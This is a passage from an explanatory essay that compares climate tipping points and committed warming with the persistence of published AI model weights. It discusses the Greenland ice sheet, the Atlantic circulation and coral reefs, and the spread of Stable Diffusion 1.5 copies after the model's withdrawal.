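All these estimates assume that emissions stop fairly soon. Early results presented at a conference in 2026 suggest that the estimates would change if emissions stopped later. *State Dependence of Zero Emissions Commitment (ZEC) in Multi-Model TIPMIP Simulations* (Gibbs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared several models in which emissions stop at different levels of warming. When emissions stopped at up to 2°C of warming, the temperature stayed nearly level afterward. When they stopped at higher levels, the models differed more, and most showed further warming.

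Watanabe and Watanabe (2026), in *Understanding mechanisms of the Zero Emission Commitment using MIROC-ES2L*, found a similar pattern in a single model when they stopped emissions at points between 2 and 8°C of warming. The planet tended to cool when emissions stopped early and to warm when they stopped late. Both studies are conference abstracts, and Gibbs and colleagues call their comparison preliminary. But the simple model of Sanderson and colleagues gives a reason to expect the pattern, because the unrealised warming in the ocean grows faster than the cooling from carbon uptake as total emissions grow. Hausfather adds that a world 3 or 4°C warmer might release more carbon from thawing permafrost, which would continue to add warming after human emissions stopped.

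The estimates also assume that only CO₂ emissions change, but people emit other things that affect the climate. Sulphate aerosols, tiny particles that come largely from burning coal and oil, cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but they fall out of the air soon after emissions stop. Several readers of Schmidt's post pointed out that stopping fossil fuel use would therefore end this cooling. Schmidt called this "a very good point" and said he was fairly sure that Matthews and Weaver had not assessed it.

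The IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C of warming estimated the effect of stopping emissions of aerosols and other greenhouse gases as well as CO₂. As Hausfather reports its results, stopping aerosols along with CO₂ would leave the world about 0.4°C warmer than stopping CO₂ alone. Stopping all greenhouse gases but not aerosols would leave it about 0.5°C cooler by 2100, mainly because methane largely disappears from the air in about 12 years. If all greenhouse gas and aerosol emissions stopped at once, the temperature would rise for about twenty years and then fall, ending about 0.2°C lower by 2100, give or take 0.5°C.

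Over longer periods the other greenhouse gases may matter more. The Paris Agreement's target is net zero for all greenhouse gases, meaning that removals balance whatever people still emit. A 2026 paper in *Nature Climate Change* by Nathaniel Tarshish and colleagues estimates that the global average temperature would fall by at least 0.6°C in the centuries after the world reaches this target, because the warming from methane and other short-lived gases would fade (summarised in the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline*, 2026). *Cooling after net zero*, a conference abstract by Tarshish, Jeevanjee and Fung (2025), put the chance of some decline above 95% and the median decline at 40% of the warming.

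This is consistent with the results of Gibbs and colleagues, who modelled an end to CO₂ emissions alone and found continued warming mainly above 2°C. The decline Tarshish found depends on the world reaching net zero this century and staying there for centuries, which no government can promise.

Some damage would continue even if temperatures held steady or fell. Glaciers and ice sheets respond slowly to past warming, and some estimates that Hausfather cites put the further sea-level rise that is already unavoidable at 80 centimetres or more. The sea would also keep acidifying as it absorbed CO₂. Committed warming can therefore be close to zero while committed sea-level rise is large, even before counting any thresholds in the ice sheets.

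### Irreversible and avoidable

In a short 2013 article in *Science*, *Irreversible Does Not Mean Unavoidable*, Damon Matthews and the atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon described how people were misreading this research. They accept that the warming from past CO₂ emissions is irreversible for at least 1,000 years. The same physics that keeps the temperature from rising after emissions stop also keeps it from falling much, unless people remove CO₂ from the air. But further warming depends on future emissions, so people can still avoid it.

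The confusion had two sources. Some readers thought the warming expected at constant concentrations would happen whatever people did. Others heard that past warming was irreversible and concluded that future warming was inevitable. Either mistake makes cutting emissions look pointless. According to Skeptical Science, a website that answers common misconceptions about climate science, this can lead people to give up on cuts and either plan only to adapt or start deliberately intervening in the climate.

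Freedman (2013), in *Two Key Climate Change Concepts Are 'Misunderstood'*, reports that policymakers had repeatedly cited a 2010 US National Research Council report, which Matthews and Solomon had helped to write, to justify delay. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe told Freedman that the misconceptions were more common among policymakers than among the public, and admitted that she herself had said some change was inevitable. But the persistence of the warming is a reason to cut emissions sooner, because avoiding a tonne of CO₂ is worth more if that tonne would warm the planet for a thousand years than if its warming would fade within a decade.

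Schmidt doubted that the distinction made much practical difference. He wrote in *Climate change commitments* that nobody was going to stop all emissions soon, so the world would keep warming under every realistic scenario and people would have to adapt. He later told Freedman that plausible cuts would have no detectable effect on temperature trends for a couple of decades. This reasoning is right for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who needs a forecast and cannot change global emissions. But a government deciding whether to approve a coal plant needs to know what its decision would change, and a forecast that already includes the plant's emissions cannot show this.

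Sanderson and colleagues note that scientists have used "warming in the pipeline" for both the warming at constant concentrations and the net change after emissions stop. They call the first the "thermal pipeline" instead. One referee disliked this term and suggested going back to "warming in the pipeline", but Sanderson declined on the discussion page because that would bring back the ambiguity.

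A claim about committed warming is incomplete without its assumptions about what stops and what stays fixed. "We are committed to another half a degree" could be true if concentrations stay constant and false if emissions stop. A claim that AI has already committed society to some change needs the same details, because without them nobody can tell whether the change is still avoidable.

For CO₂, much of the delay comes from the time people take to replace what they have built. Power plants, refineries and pipelines last for several decades, and Matthews and Solomon thought that this "societal inertia" mattered more for future warming than the inertia of the climate, as Freedman reports. The future emissions from this infrastructure resemble the bank of CFCs in old refrigerators, but they are easier to prevent. Somebody has to collect and destroy the CFCs, which already exist, while the coal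 that a power plant would burn in twenty years is still in the ground and will do no harm if it stays there. The 660 billion tonnes is a forecast of what owners will emit if nobody makes them stop. A government can close a coal plant early if it is willing to pay the owner and replace the electricity, whereas nobody can speed up the deep ocean's response.

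## Ice sheets, ocean currents and coral reefs: thresholds in the climate system

Once people stop emitting carbon dioxide, the global temperature should roughly level off. Some parts of the climate system might keep changing anyway, because past a threshold their own change causes more change. Climate scientists call these parts tipping elements. Each has a control variable, which is the quantity that pushes it towards its threshold, such as global temperature for an ice sheet. Tipping is closer than ozone loss or committed warming to what people mean by a point of no return for AI, but scientists agree less about it.

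### A threshold in one equation

The simplest model of such a threshold is

dx/dt = a + x − x³

Here x is the state of the system, such as the size of an ice sheet on some convenient scale, a is the control variable and t is time. The x term is a self-reinforcing feedback, since the further x is from zero, the faster this term pushes it further away. The −x³ term opposes this feedback, weakly when x is near zero but strongly enough to outweigh it when x is far from zero.

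The system is in equilibrium where dx/dt is zero. When a = 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. The outer two equilibria are stable. If x moves from −1 to −0.9, the rate of change is −0.9 + 0.729 = −0.171, so x falls back to −1. The middle equilibrium is the boundary between the two stable states, and it is unstable, like a ball balanced on a hilltop between two valleys. At x = 0.1 the rate of change is +0.099, so x moves away from zero and ends up at 1.

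Suppose that the system starts in the lower state and a rises slowly. The lower state and the hilltop move towards each other, and they meet where

1 − 3x² = 0, so x = −1/√3 ≈ −0.577

At equilibrium a = x³ − x, which at this point gives a = 2/(3√3), or about 0.385. Above that value the lower state no longer exists, and x climbs to the upper state at about 1.15. This loss of the lower state is called a fold bifurcation. Lowering a to just under 0.385 does not return x to the lower state, because the upper state still exists there. The upper state disappears only when a falls below −2/(3√3), or about −0.385, and x then drops to about −1.15.

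| Control variable a | State x while a rises | State x while a falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1.19 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |

The two columns differ in the middle rows, and this difference is the hysteresis. Undoing the change requires lowering a by 0.77 from the value at which it happened.

Shallow lakes, for example, can turn from clear to murky when phosphorus from farms and sewage feeds algae. *Status of Earth system tipping points* (Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues, 2025), a chapter of the Global Tipping Points Report 2025, gives a threshold of 80 to 120 milligrams of phosphorus per cubic metre for a lake to turn murky, but 40 to 60 for it to clear again. One reason for the difference is that the mud stores phosphorus during the years of pollution and releases it afterwards. If a council cut phosphorus from 130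 to 70 milligrams per cubic metre, the lake would probably still be murky.

### Tipping slowly, by chance or by speed

The fold describes tipping by a slowly crossed threshold. A system can also tip before it reaches the threshold if a random disturbance pushes it over the hilltop, which is called tipping by noise. When a = 0, the disturbance has to move x by 1. When a = 0.3, the lower state is at −0.79 and the hilltop at −0.34, so a disturbance of 0.45 is enough. For a coral reef, the disturbance might be a heatwave that kills corals already weakened by years of warm water.

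The third possibility is that the control variable changes too fast. A passenger standing on a bus may stay upright if it pulls away gently but fall if it pulls away quickly, even though it reaches the same speed both times. The fold equation above can't tip this way. As long as a stays below 0.385, x always falls when it is at −0.577, so it can't climb past that point however fast a changes. In *To tip or not to tip*, a preprint from June 2026, Börner and Dijkstra use a related equation in which the stable states also shift as the control variable rises. The threshold is at 1, and they raise the control variable only to 0.7. The system keeps up with its moving stable state when the rise takes 200 units of time, but when the rise takes 143 units, the system falls behind, ends up on the wrong side of the boundary and tips.

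These kinds of tipping differ in how they can be prevented and whether they give warning. *Earth System Tipping Points and Risks* (Abrams, Armstrong McKay and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting the total change to prevent the first kind, limiting the speed of change to prevent the third, and relieving other stresses on the system to protect it against noise. As a system approaches a fold, it recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the fold equation, the recovery time rises from 0.5 at a = 0 to about 1.2 at a = 0.3, and researchers look for this slowing in real data. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) notes that tipping by noise or by speed does not produce this signal, so a system that shows no slowing may still tip.

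### The Greenland ice sheet

Greenland's ice sheet holds enough water to raise the sea by about seven metres. Much of its surface stays frozen because the air at that height is cold. When the ice melts, the surface sinks into warmer air and melts faster. Once the surface falls below a critical height, this feedback could destroy the sheet even if global warming stopped or reversed.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues put Greenland's threshold between 0.8 and 3.4°C of global warming above the pre-industrial level. The upper end was 3°C in the 2023 edition of their report, and they raised it after a 2024 study found that nearly all the ice would melt at 3.2 to 3.4°C. Current warming is about 1.3 to 1.4°C, according to the Potsdam Institute's *Bleaching, Melting, Slowing*, so the world may already have passed the threshold or may still be up to about two degrees below it.

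The ice sheet's collapse would take 1,000 to 10,000 years, and would be faster in a hotter world. There would be no sudden visible change when the temperature crossed the threshold. The sheet lost about 196 cubic kilometres of ice a year between 2010 and 2022. At that rate it would take about 800 years to raise sea level by 0.4 metres, though the melting will probably speed up.

Armstrong McKay and colleagues describe a 2024 modelling study in which 0.4 metres was a threshold. Once the southern part of the simulated ice sheet had melted by more than this amount, it could regrow completely only if greenhouse gas concentrations fell below their pre-industrial level, and regrowth took tens of thousands of years. This is hysteresis in the strict sense, because returning to pre-industrial concentrations did not fully restore the ice.

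Evidence from the past supports the threshold better than the hysteresis. The ice sheet partly collapsed between 130,000 and 115,000 years ago, when the world was at most about 1.5°C warmer than in pre-industrial times. It may have lost more ice around 400,000 years ago, during a warm period that lasted longer and was perhaps slightly hotter. Such large losses from modest warming suggest that a feedback amplified them. However, the Earth's orbit was different in those periods, and scientists cannot tell from the losses alone how much cooling it took to bring the ice back, so they rely on models to estimate it.

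About 30 centimetres of sea-level rise from Greenland may already be committed whatever happens to emissions, even if the sheet has not tipped.

### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation is a system of currents that carries warm surface water north. Near Greenland the water cools, becomes denser, sinks and returns south at depth. The circulation also carries salt north, which makes the water denser still. If rain and meltwater dilute the North Atlantic, less water sinks and the circulation weakens. A weaker circulation brings less salt, so the water becomes less dense and even less of it sinks. A collapse of the circulation would cool the North Atlantic strongly and disrupt the weather in Europe and the tropics.

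Estimates of the circulation's threshold are much less certain than those for Greenland. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 review led by Armstrong McKay that put it between 1.4 and 8°C of warming, with low confidence. The 2025 report assigns medium confidence to the claim that the circulation can tip, and does not rule out tipping at current warming. These ratings express confidence that a system could tip under plausible future conditions, not the probability that it will.

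Börner and Dijkstra's preprint helps to explain why the range is so wide. They analysed simulations from a large climate model in which the circulation has two stable states, one strong and one collapsed. The simulations combine different paths of carbon dioxide with different fixed rates of fresh water entering the ocean surface. With 180,000 cubic metres of fresh water a second, the circulation weakened and then recovered under intermediate emissions, and collapsed only under high emissions. With 450,000 cubic metres a second, it collapsed under intermediate emissions too. The carbon dioxide threshold therefore depends on how much fresh water enters the ocean, and cannot be expressed as a single temperature.

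The speed of the rise in carbon dioxide also mattered. In the simulations with more fresh water, the circulation collapsed when carbon dioxide rose by 2.5 parts per million a year, close to the pace of recent years, but not when it rose by 0.5. A slow rise over centuries could strengthen the circulation. A temperature limit alone would not guard against this danger, because it restricts the amount of warming but not its speed.

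A collapse would take decades to centuries. In the high-emissions simulation, most of it happened between now and 2200. Measurements suggest that the current may have weakened by about 15% over the past fifty years. Some researchers have found statistical signs that a collapse could begin within decades, but others doubt that such signs can predict when it would begin.

Evidence for hysteresis in ocean circulation comes from models with two stable states and from geological records of abrupt switches to a weak or collapsed circulation. The records show that the real ocean can change state, but they are less informative about whether warming would cause such a change. Armstrong McKay and colleagues report that the IPCC considers many climate models too stable. If the IPCC is right, those models understate the risk.

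### Warm-water coral reefs

Reef-building corals depend on algae that live in their tissue and feed them by photosynthesis. In a long marine heatwave, the corals expel the algae and turn white, or bleach. Most recover if the water cools soon enough and stays cool long enough. When heatwaves come too close together, many corals die, and seaweed and other algae can take over the reef. Young corals need existing reef to settle on, so the more coral dies, the harder it is for new coral to replace it.

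This feedback works within a reef or a cluster of neighbouring reefs, so a dead reef in Australia does not kill one in the Caribbean. The global threshold of 1.2°C (range 1 to 1.5°C) summarises many local thresholds, and losses occur worldwide because heatwaves hit many reefs at once. Between 2023 and April 2025, 84% of the world's reefs experienced enough heat to cause bleaching, compared with 66% in the previous global bleaching event from 2014 to 2017.

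Coral reefs tip much faster than ice sheets. A heatwave can kill corals within months, and about 14% of the world's coral disappeared between 2009 and 2018. Field studies have documented many reefs that shifted to another state, such as dominance by algae, and did not recover. This is direct evidence that the damage can persist, which we lack for the future of Greenland's ice sheet. But the evidence comes from individual reefs, and no one has been able to test how many would recover if the oceans cooled again.

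When the 2025 report appeared, Science News's *Coral collapse signals Earth's first climate tipping point* (2025) announced that the planet had "officially passed its first climate tipping point", though no organisation has the authority to make this official. The report itself claims that warming has passed the central estimate of the reefs' threshold. McField, Pearce-Kelly and Roman-Cuesta (2025), in *Warm Water Coral Reef Chapter Q&A*, add that 2024 was hotter than the upper end of the estimated range. One hot year would be little evidence that an ice sheet had passed its threshold, but it matters for corals because they can die in one summer.

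The estimate may be too pessimistic. A 2024 review found that most projections of coral loss give a single outcome and no probabilities, and that researchers disproportionately cite the methods that predict the worst losses. Laboratory work also suggests that many coral species in the Indian and Pacific oceans could evolve enough heat tolerance to cope with warming within the limits of the Paris Agreement. Armstrong McKay and colleagues kept their estimate because nobody has confirmed this on real reefs, where corals also face pollution, overfishing and disease. They were probably right to do so, since widespread coral deaths are already happening at current temperatures.

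### Passing a threshold and coming back

Crossing a threshold does not always cause tipping. A slow system takes time to respond, and if the control variable returns soon enough, the system can return to its old state. This is an overshoot. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting tipping point thresholds in a changing climate*, worked out how far and for how long a system can exceed its threshold. If the temperature rises above the threshold and falls back in a symmetrical curve, the system will not tip as long as

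χ < 16τ²/t²

Here t is the time spent above the threshold, and τ is the time the system takes to recover from a small disturbance at the final stabilized temperature. The quantity χ is the peak temperature excess over the threshold, divided by the difference between the threshold and that final temperature.

Suppose the threshold is 2°C, the final temperature is 1.5°C and τ is 50 years. If the world stays above 2°C for 200 years, the right-hand side equals 1 and the excess can be up to 0.5°C. If it stays there twice as long, the limit falls to a quarter of that, or 0.125°C. A system ten times as fast, with a τ of 5 years, could withstand the 0.5°C excess for only 20 years.

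The fold equation shows where the square comes from. When a is slightly above 0.385, the lower state no longer exists, but x still changes very slowly near where that state was. It takes x about π/√(√3ε) units of time to pass through this region, where ε is the amount by which a exceeds 0.385. That is about 24 units for an excess of 0.01 and about 12 for an excess of 0.04, so quadrupling the excess halves the time left to turn back.

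Ritchie and colleagues tested the rule on simple models of four tipping elements. In their model of the Atlantic circulation, they set the threshold at 4°C of warming. The circulation shut down when warming peaked at 5°C and took about 3,500 years to return to 1.5°C, but it weakened only temporarily when warming peaked at 6°C and returned in 1,150 years. The world had to cool below 4°C before the circulation could recover, because the current had already weakened so much.

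The same overshoot can be safe for one element and disastrous for another. When warming peaked at 3.5°C and took 350 years to return to 1.5°C, the model ice cap melted, while the Amazon rainforest survived because the temperature never reached its threshold. When warming peaked at 5°C and returned to 1.5°C in 120 years, the forest died back, but the ice cap survived the brief peak because it responds slowly.

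These are deliberately simple models with assumed thresholds, so the temperatures and dates are not forecasts. The study also assumes that the temperature comes down again, which on this schedule would probably require people to remove a lot of carbon dioxide from the air. Armstrong McKay and colleagues call the technology for doing so at scale hypothetical. Crossing the threshold is thus a different event from reaching the point of no return, which happens when nobody can bring the temperature down fast enough.

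Peter Cox, one of the study's authors, told Mongabay in *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021) that "there is always value in trying to slow and reverse climate change". In the same article, the researcher Steven Lade worried that people would think the study meant they could wait a century before acting. The formula gives little support for waiting, since each decade above the threshold reduces the excess that a system can survive, and some of the fastest systems can survive only a few years above it.

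### The dispute over tipping points

Kopp and colleagues think that climate scientists should mostly stop organising their work around tipping points. They object first that the concept has no settled meaning. In popular use, a tipping point is both sudden and self-sustaining. The loss of an ice sheet sustains itself but is not sudden on a human timescale. The loss of Arctic summer sea ice, the first climate tipping point that scientists proposed, seems not to sustain itself, because the ice shrinks in proportion to the warming. Other researchers have stretched the term to cover clean energy prices and food waste.

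They also point out that in some climate models the Atlantic circulation collapses in one run and survives in another with exactly the same greenhouse gas emissions. If a threshold existed, they argue, identical emissions should always produce the same result. The differing runs show that no single level of emissions separates safety from collapse, but they are weaker evidence against thresholds in general, because tipping caused by noise (random fluctuations) would produce the same pattern. Chance can decide whether a system close to a fold tips, but the fold still determines how large a disturbance is needed to tip it.

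The second complaint is that the thresholds are too uncertain to guide policy. If scientists knew the ice sheets would collapse at exactly 1.50°C, governments would have a reason to make an extraordinary effort to stop at 1.49°C. A range of 1.4 to 8°C gives them no such reason. Kopp and colleagues propose a good test, which is to ask what anyone would do if, and only if, they knew a tipping point was near. For most climate tipping points, the only candidates besides faster emissions cuts are emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. Some coastal planners already prepare for rapid ice-sheet loss, which they can do without the concept of a tipping point.

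Tipping points affect at least one ordinary policy decision. A government might plan to exceed a temperature target for some decades and cool the world later. This plan might be reasonable if all the damage faded as the temperature fell. It is much riskier if an ice sheet or a reef could tip in the meantime and stay that way, even if nobody knows the exact threshold.

The third complaint is that people mistake the 1.5°C limit for a physical tipping point. Governments chose the limit in the Paris Agreement by weighing many kinds of harm, including harm to the most vulnerable countries, and it is not a property of the climate system. Yet surveys and interviews in 2017 found that even participants in the climate negotiations often made this mistake, and people still write of "the 1.5°C tipping point". The title of the 2022 review, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate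 tipping points*, probably added to the confusion, although the review found nothing physically special about 1.5°C and concluded that the world might already have crossed five thresholds. The Potsdam Institute's summary of the 2025 report could mislead readers in the same way when it says that several systems, including Greenland, may tip "just above 1.5 °C", since the range for Greenland is 0.8°C to 3.4°C.

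Kopp and colleagues fear that this mistake will lead people to support reckless emergency measures, to despair once the world passes 1.5°C, or to stop trusting scientists when no catastrophe follows. They present these as hypotheses, and so far the evidence is thin. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points and people who read about gradual climate change did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was. This suggests that reading about tipping points doesn't inspire people to act, but there is no sign that it causes despair either.

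Two papers from 2026 try to fix the definition of a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues, including Armstrong McKay and Ritchie, require a self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. The feedback must be strong enough that one unit of change leads to at least one more. If each unit led to only half a unit, the additions would shrink to a quarter, an eighth and so on, and the total would never exceed twice the original change. Persistence means that the system will not return to its earlier state by itself when conditions do, though people may still be able to restore it. Their definition excludes the spread of smartphones, which had a feedback and a lasting effect but no sharp threshold.

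Abrams and colleagues answer the complaint about uncertainty by describing thresholds as surfaces, made up of the combinations of conditions at which a system tips. They say the Amazon might survive 50% clearance in a cool, wet climate and collapse after 20% in a hot, dry one, whereas a common claim is that it will die back once people have cleared 40% of it. A surface is more realistic than a single number, and it explains some of the disagreement between estimates. But it also makes the threshold harder to find, because researchers have to measure several quantities and how they interact.

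Börner and Dijkstra instead define tipping as an event in which a self-reinforcing feedback drives a lasting change out of proportion to its cause. To test for it, researchers fit a simple model in which the system responds in proportion to the control variable. If the model works before the change but fails afterwards, and a known feedback explains the failure, the system has tipped. The test can therefore confirm tipping only after it has happened. The definition also allows for reversible tipping, so a tipped system might return to its earlier state as soon as conditions do. Under the definition of Abrams and colleagues it could not, so the term still has no settled meaning.

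In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists interview with McKenzie (2025), *‘Metaphors can grow legs’*, Armstrong McKay concedes that people often present thresholds as far more definite than they are. He still finds the concept useful because it conveys "irreversible lock-in", meaning that a society can commit itself to a large change long before the change is complete. A smooth curve of damage against temperature hides this. He also rejects the fatalism that worries Kopp and colleagues, because people can still avoid other thresholds after passing one. A 2018 paper suggested that several elements might tip each other and carry the world from about 2°C of warming to 4°C over a thousand years, but Armstrong McKay says there is little evidence for such a global threshold.

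### What a claim about tipping has to specify

A claim that something has a tipping point can be checked only if it includes five things. The first two are the state that changes, such as the volume of ice on Greenland, and the control variable that drives the change. The third is the feedback, with a reason to think it is strong enough to sustain the change by itself. The fourth is the threshold, given as a range along with the other conditions the range depends on. The fifth is evidence that the system would follow a different path back if the control variable were reversed.

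Evidence about whether a system returns when the control variable does is the evidence people most often leave out, and the easiest to get wrong. Börner and Dijkstra point out that a system with no threshold can seem to show hysteresis if it responds slowly. A thick stone wall heated by the sun all day is still warm at dusk, when the air is as cool as it was at breakfast. It will be cold by morning, so it has not tipped. To show real hysteresis, researchers have to hold the control variable at its old value long enough to see whether the system returns. They can do this in a model or a small lake, but not in the Atlantic.

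Claims about AI need the same details. Dahlgren compares the singularity with climate thresholds, and self-improvement is a plausible feedback. Showing that it could cause tipping would require naming the control variable, perhaps computing power or the share of AI research that AIs do. It would also require evidence that each improvement leads to at least one more of the same size, and that restoring the earlier conditions, for instance by removing the computing power, would not stop the process.

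## Published model weights: what remains after a model is withdrawn

Like CFCs, a published AI model can keep doing harm after its developer stops supplying it. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and modify the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own or a partner's servers and let people use the model only over the internet. If people abuse a hosted model, the developer can ban them, change the model or switch it off. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model open-weight. They can later take down the download page, but copies people already have will still work.

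*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw access or see what people do with the model, and that users can train it further until its safeguards stop working. The same properties also have benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient records to anyone, and scientists can repeat an old experiment because nobody can retire the model they used. Some people therefore want published weights to persist, whereas nobody benefits from CFCs staying in the air.

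### Exact, cheap and private copies

A copy of a model's weights is identical to the original, so it works just as well. Copying is also easy. Barnett (2026), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, writes in *The Closing Window* that the weights of today's top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Barnett adds that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. A government could find the data centre where a company trains a model far more easily than it could find everyone who runs a copy.

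Size still limits who can use the largest models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that running and modifying them takes so much computing power and skill that well-resourced groups pose most of the misuse risk. Image models are much smaller, and many run on a home computer.

Releasing weights only to a select group does not reliably keep them from everyone else. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of LLaMA 1, a language model that Meta released in March 2023 with restrictions on who could use it. Such restrictions are hard to enforce because users can pass the files to one another, so the weights may in effect be available to everyone.

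### Why nobody can prove a deletion

Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem" and argues that if a company deleted a dangerous model on a government's orders, a rival government would have no way to confirm it. Ordinary training spreads many copies of the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Even a tamper-proof log of the training would not prove that no copies remain, because someone might have extracted the weights by measuring the physical behaviour of the hardware, which the company could do more easily than an outside thief.

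Air samples revealed unreported CFC-11, but a copied file leaves nothing comparable to measure. Barnett thinks that if the weights had gone only to a small group, the authorities might be able to stop them spreading further but would find it extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had already made another copy.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5 is an open-weight model that makes pictures from written descriptions. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company Runway created it with funding from Stability AI. It was trained on LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned images from the non-profit LAION.

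On 20 December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory published David Thiel's report *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel searched the LAION dataset for known images of child sexual abuse, partly by comparing digital fingerprints. He found 3,226 suspected images, and outside parties confirmed 1,008 of them, as 404 Media reported. LAION took its datasets offline the same week.

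It is uncertain how much these images affected the model. According to the report, as quoted by 404 Media, a model can combine what it has separately learned about children and about sex, so it could produce such pictures even if none were in its training data, though the illegal images probably had some influence. The weights also do not simply store the training pictures. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that recovered near copies of only 109 out of 350,000 heavily duplicated training images.

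Thiel urged legitimate websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion so that those versions would disappear from "all but the darkest corners of the internet", as Fortune (2023) put it. About eight months later, in August 2024, Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes the company as calling the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that had not been actively maintained. Around the same time, LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset. Developers could train future models on the cleaned data, but its release did not change models already trained on the old version.

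Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still easy to find after Runway withdrew it. In *"runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, on Hugging Face, a user called muhammad-mujtaba-ai advised anyone who still relied on Runway's page to "Use other instead of this." *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study with data up to January 2025, reports that the basic Stable Diffusion 1.5 model had over three million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Runway had left the site, so these must have come from someone else's copy. The number of users may be lower, because one program may fetch the same files many times.

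### What researchers have counted since

Users of open image models often publish their own variants. Most are small add-on files that teach a model one subject, such as a particular person's face. Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 variants labelled as depicting a celebrity on a popular sharing site, with 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. They also examined about 2,000 variants that imitate real people more closely. Of these, 96% depicted women, and the researchers found no sign that anyone had consented. Many variants seemed intended for sexual pictures.

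The latest count, by Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) in *Monet*, is larger in scope. They searched eight sites up to 31 May 2026 for image models whose own descriptions advertise a use that the major sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, of which 4,812 build on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, which include version 1.5. That is about a fifth of the models that name their base model. We can't tell from the total whether the problem has grown or shrunk since the Oxford study, because it includes models that copy cartoon characters, counts the same model separately on each site, and comes from a keyword search that identified only 935 models of real people.

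Both recent studies of removals show that a single site can do little. Wang and colleagues found that an archive listing models from many sites still offered 997 of its 8,318 harmful models, or 12%, after the original site had removed them. In April 2025 a large site tightened its rules, and a large number of models appeared in the archive the next day. New harmful uploads to the large site barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May.

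Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, found a much higher figure. They followed an anonymous forum where people exchange fake sexual images of real people, and collected the explicit models that its members recommended. Nearly all the links led to a single archive, and 63% of the models there had disappeared from their original site at least once but were still available. The forum's members had good reason to share links to models that were hard to find elsewhere, so 63% is probably too high for harmful models in general. It is more useful than the 12% figure for judging what determined users can get, but less useful for judging what an archive holds.

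Rules can still influence what casual users do. Among the Stable Diffusion and Flux variants that Hawkins and colleagues examined, about 4% on Hugging Face imitated real people, compared with 18% on the other site. Hugging Face prohibits content that depicts people without their consent, while the other site's rules were more permissive. The two sites also attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the gap.

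### How the copies differ from CFCs

Scientists can measure how much of a CFC is in the air, but nobody knows how many copies of a published model exist. Download counts leave out copies people pass on privately and include copies people have deleted.

The equation for the stock is also different. For CFCs it was emissions minus removal, or dC/dt = E − C/τ. For copies of a model, a comparable equation is

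dN/dt = p + bN − dN

Here N is the number of copies and p is the number that people download from the developer's page each year. The average copy leads to b new ones a year, and people delete a share d of all copies each year. Withdrawing the model sets p to zero, but the number of copies falls only if d is greater than b. If the average copy leads to 0.5 new ones a year and people delete 30% of all copies, the number will grow by about 20% a year after the withdrawal. CFC molecules do not make more CFC molecules, so b is zero for CFCs and the stock has to shrink once emissions stop.

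An incomplete clean-up can also be less useful for model weights than for CFC-11, because people can copy the weights that remain. Destroying 99.9% of the CFC-11 in the air would prevent 99.9% of its future harm. If the police deleted 99.9% of 50,000 copies of a model, 50 would remain, and if these doubled every month, there would be about 50,000 again after ten months.

No natural process deletes copies of a model. People delete files to save space, drives fail, and old models stop working with new software, but a copy that somebody looks after can last indefinitely. Laws can make people delete some copies. As Mai and colleagues explain, the United Kingdom's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime in England and Wales to create, possess or distribute an image generator made with the intention of producing child abuse images. The offence does not cover a model just because it can produce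 them, so a general-purpose model such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably stay legal. Prosecutors have not yet brought a case, and they may find it hard to prove what a seized model was made for.

The b in the equation averages over very unequal copies. A copy on a private laptop may never lead to another, while one on a public site may lead to millions. Removing a few public copies could therefore reduce b a great deal, so Thiel's request to legitimate sites was sensible even though it could not eliminate the model. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share identifiers of the models they remove, so that others can remove them too. Mai and colleagues, who work mainly at the UK government's AI Security Institute, say there is currently no established way to do this as a model moves from site to site.

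The spread of model weights has a threshold, though a different one from an ice sheet's. While only the developer has the weights, it can still decide not to release them. Once many people have them and the average copy leads to at least one more before somebody deletes it, the spread sustains itself, and taking down the original page does not reverse it. A model that few people want may never reach this threshold and may disappear. Nobody has measured how many downloads it takes to reach the threshold, so a developer has to treat publication as the last moment when it controls the weights.

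### Copies in use and harm per use

The number of copies is a poor measure of harm, because a model that sits unused on a hard drive hurts nobody. A better starting point is

harm = copies in use × harm per use

where harm per use is the average harm that people do in a year with each copy in use. If the number of copies in use changes by a fraction n each year and harm per use by a fraction q, total harm is multiplied by (1 + n)(1 + q) each year. The table compares three invented models with CFC-11, for which a tonne in the air does roughly the same harm from one year to the next.

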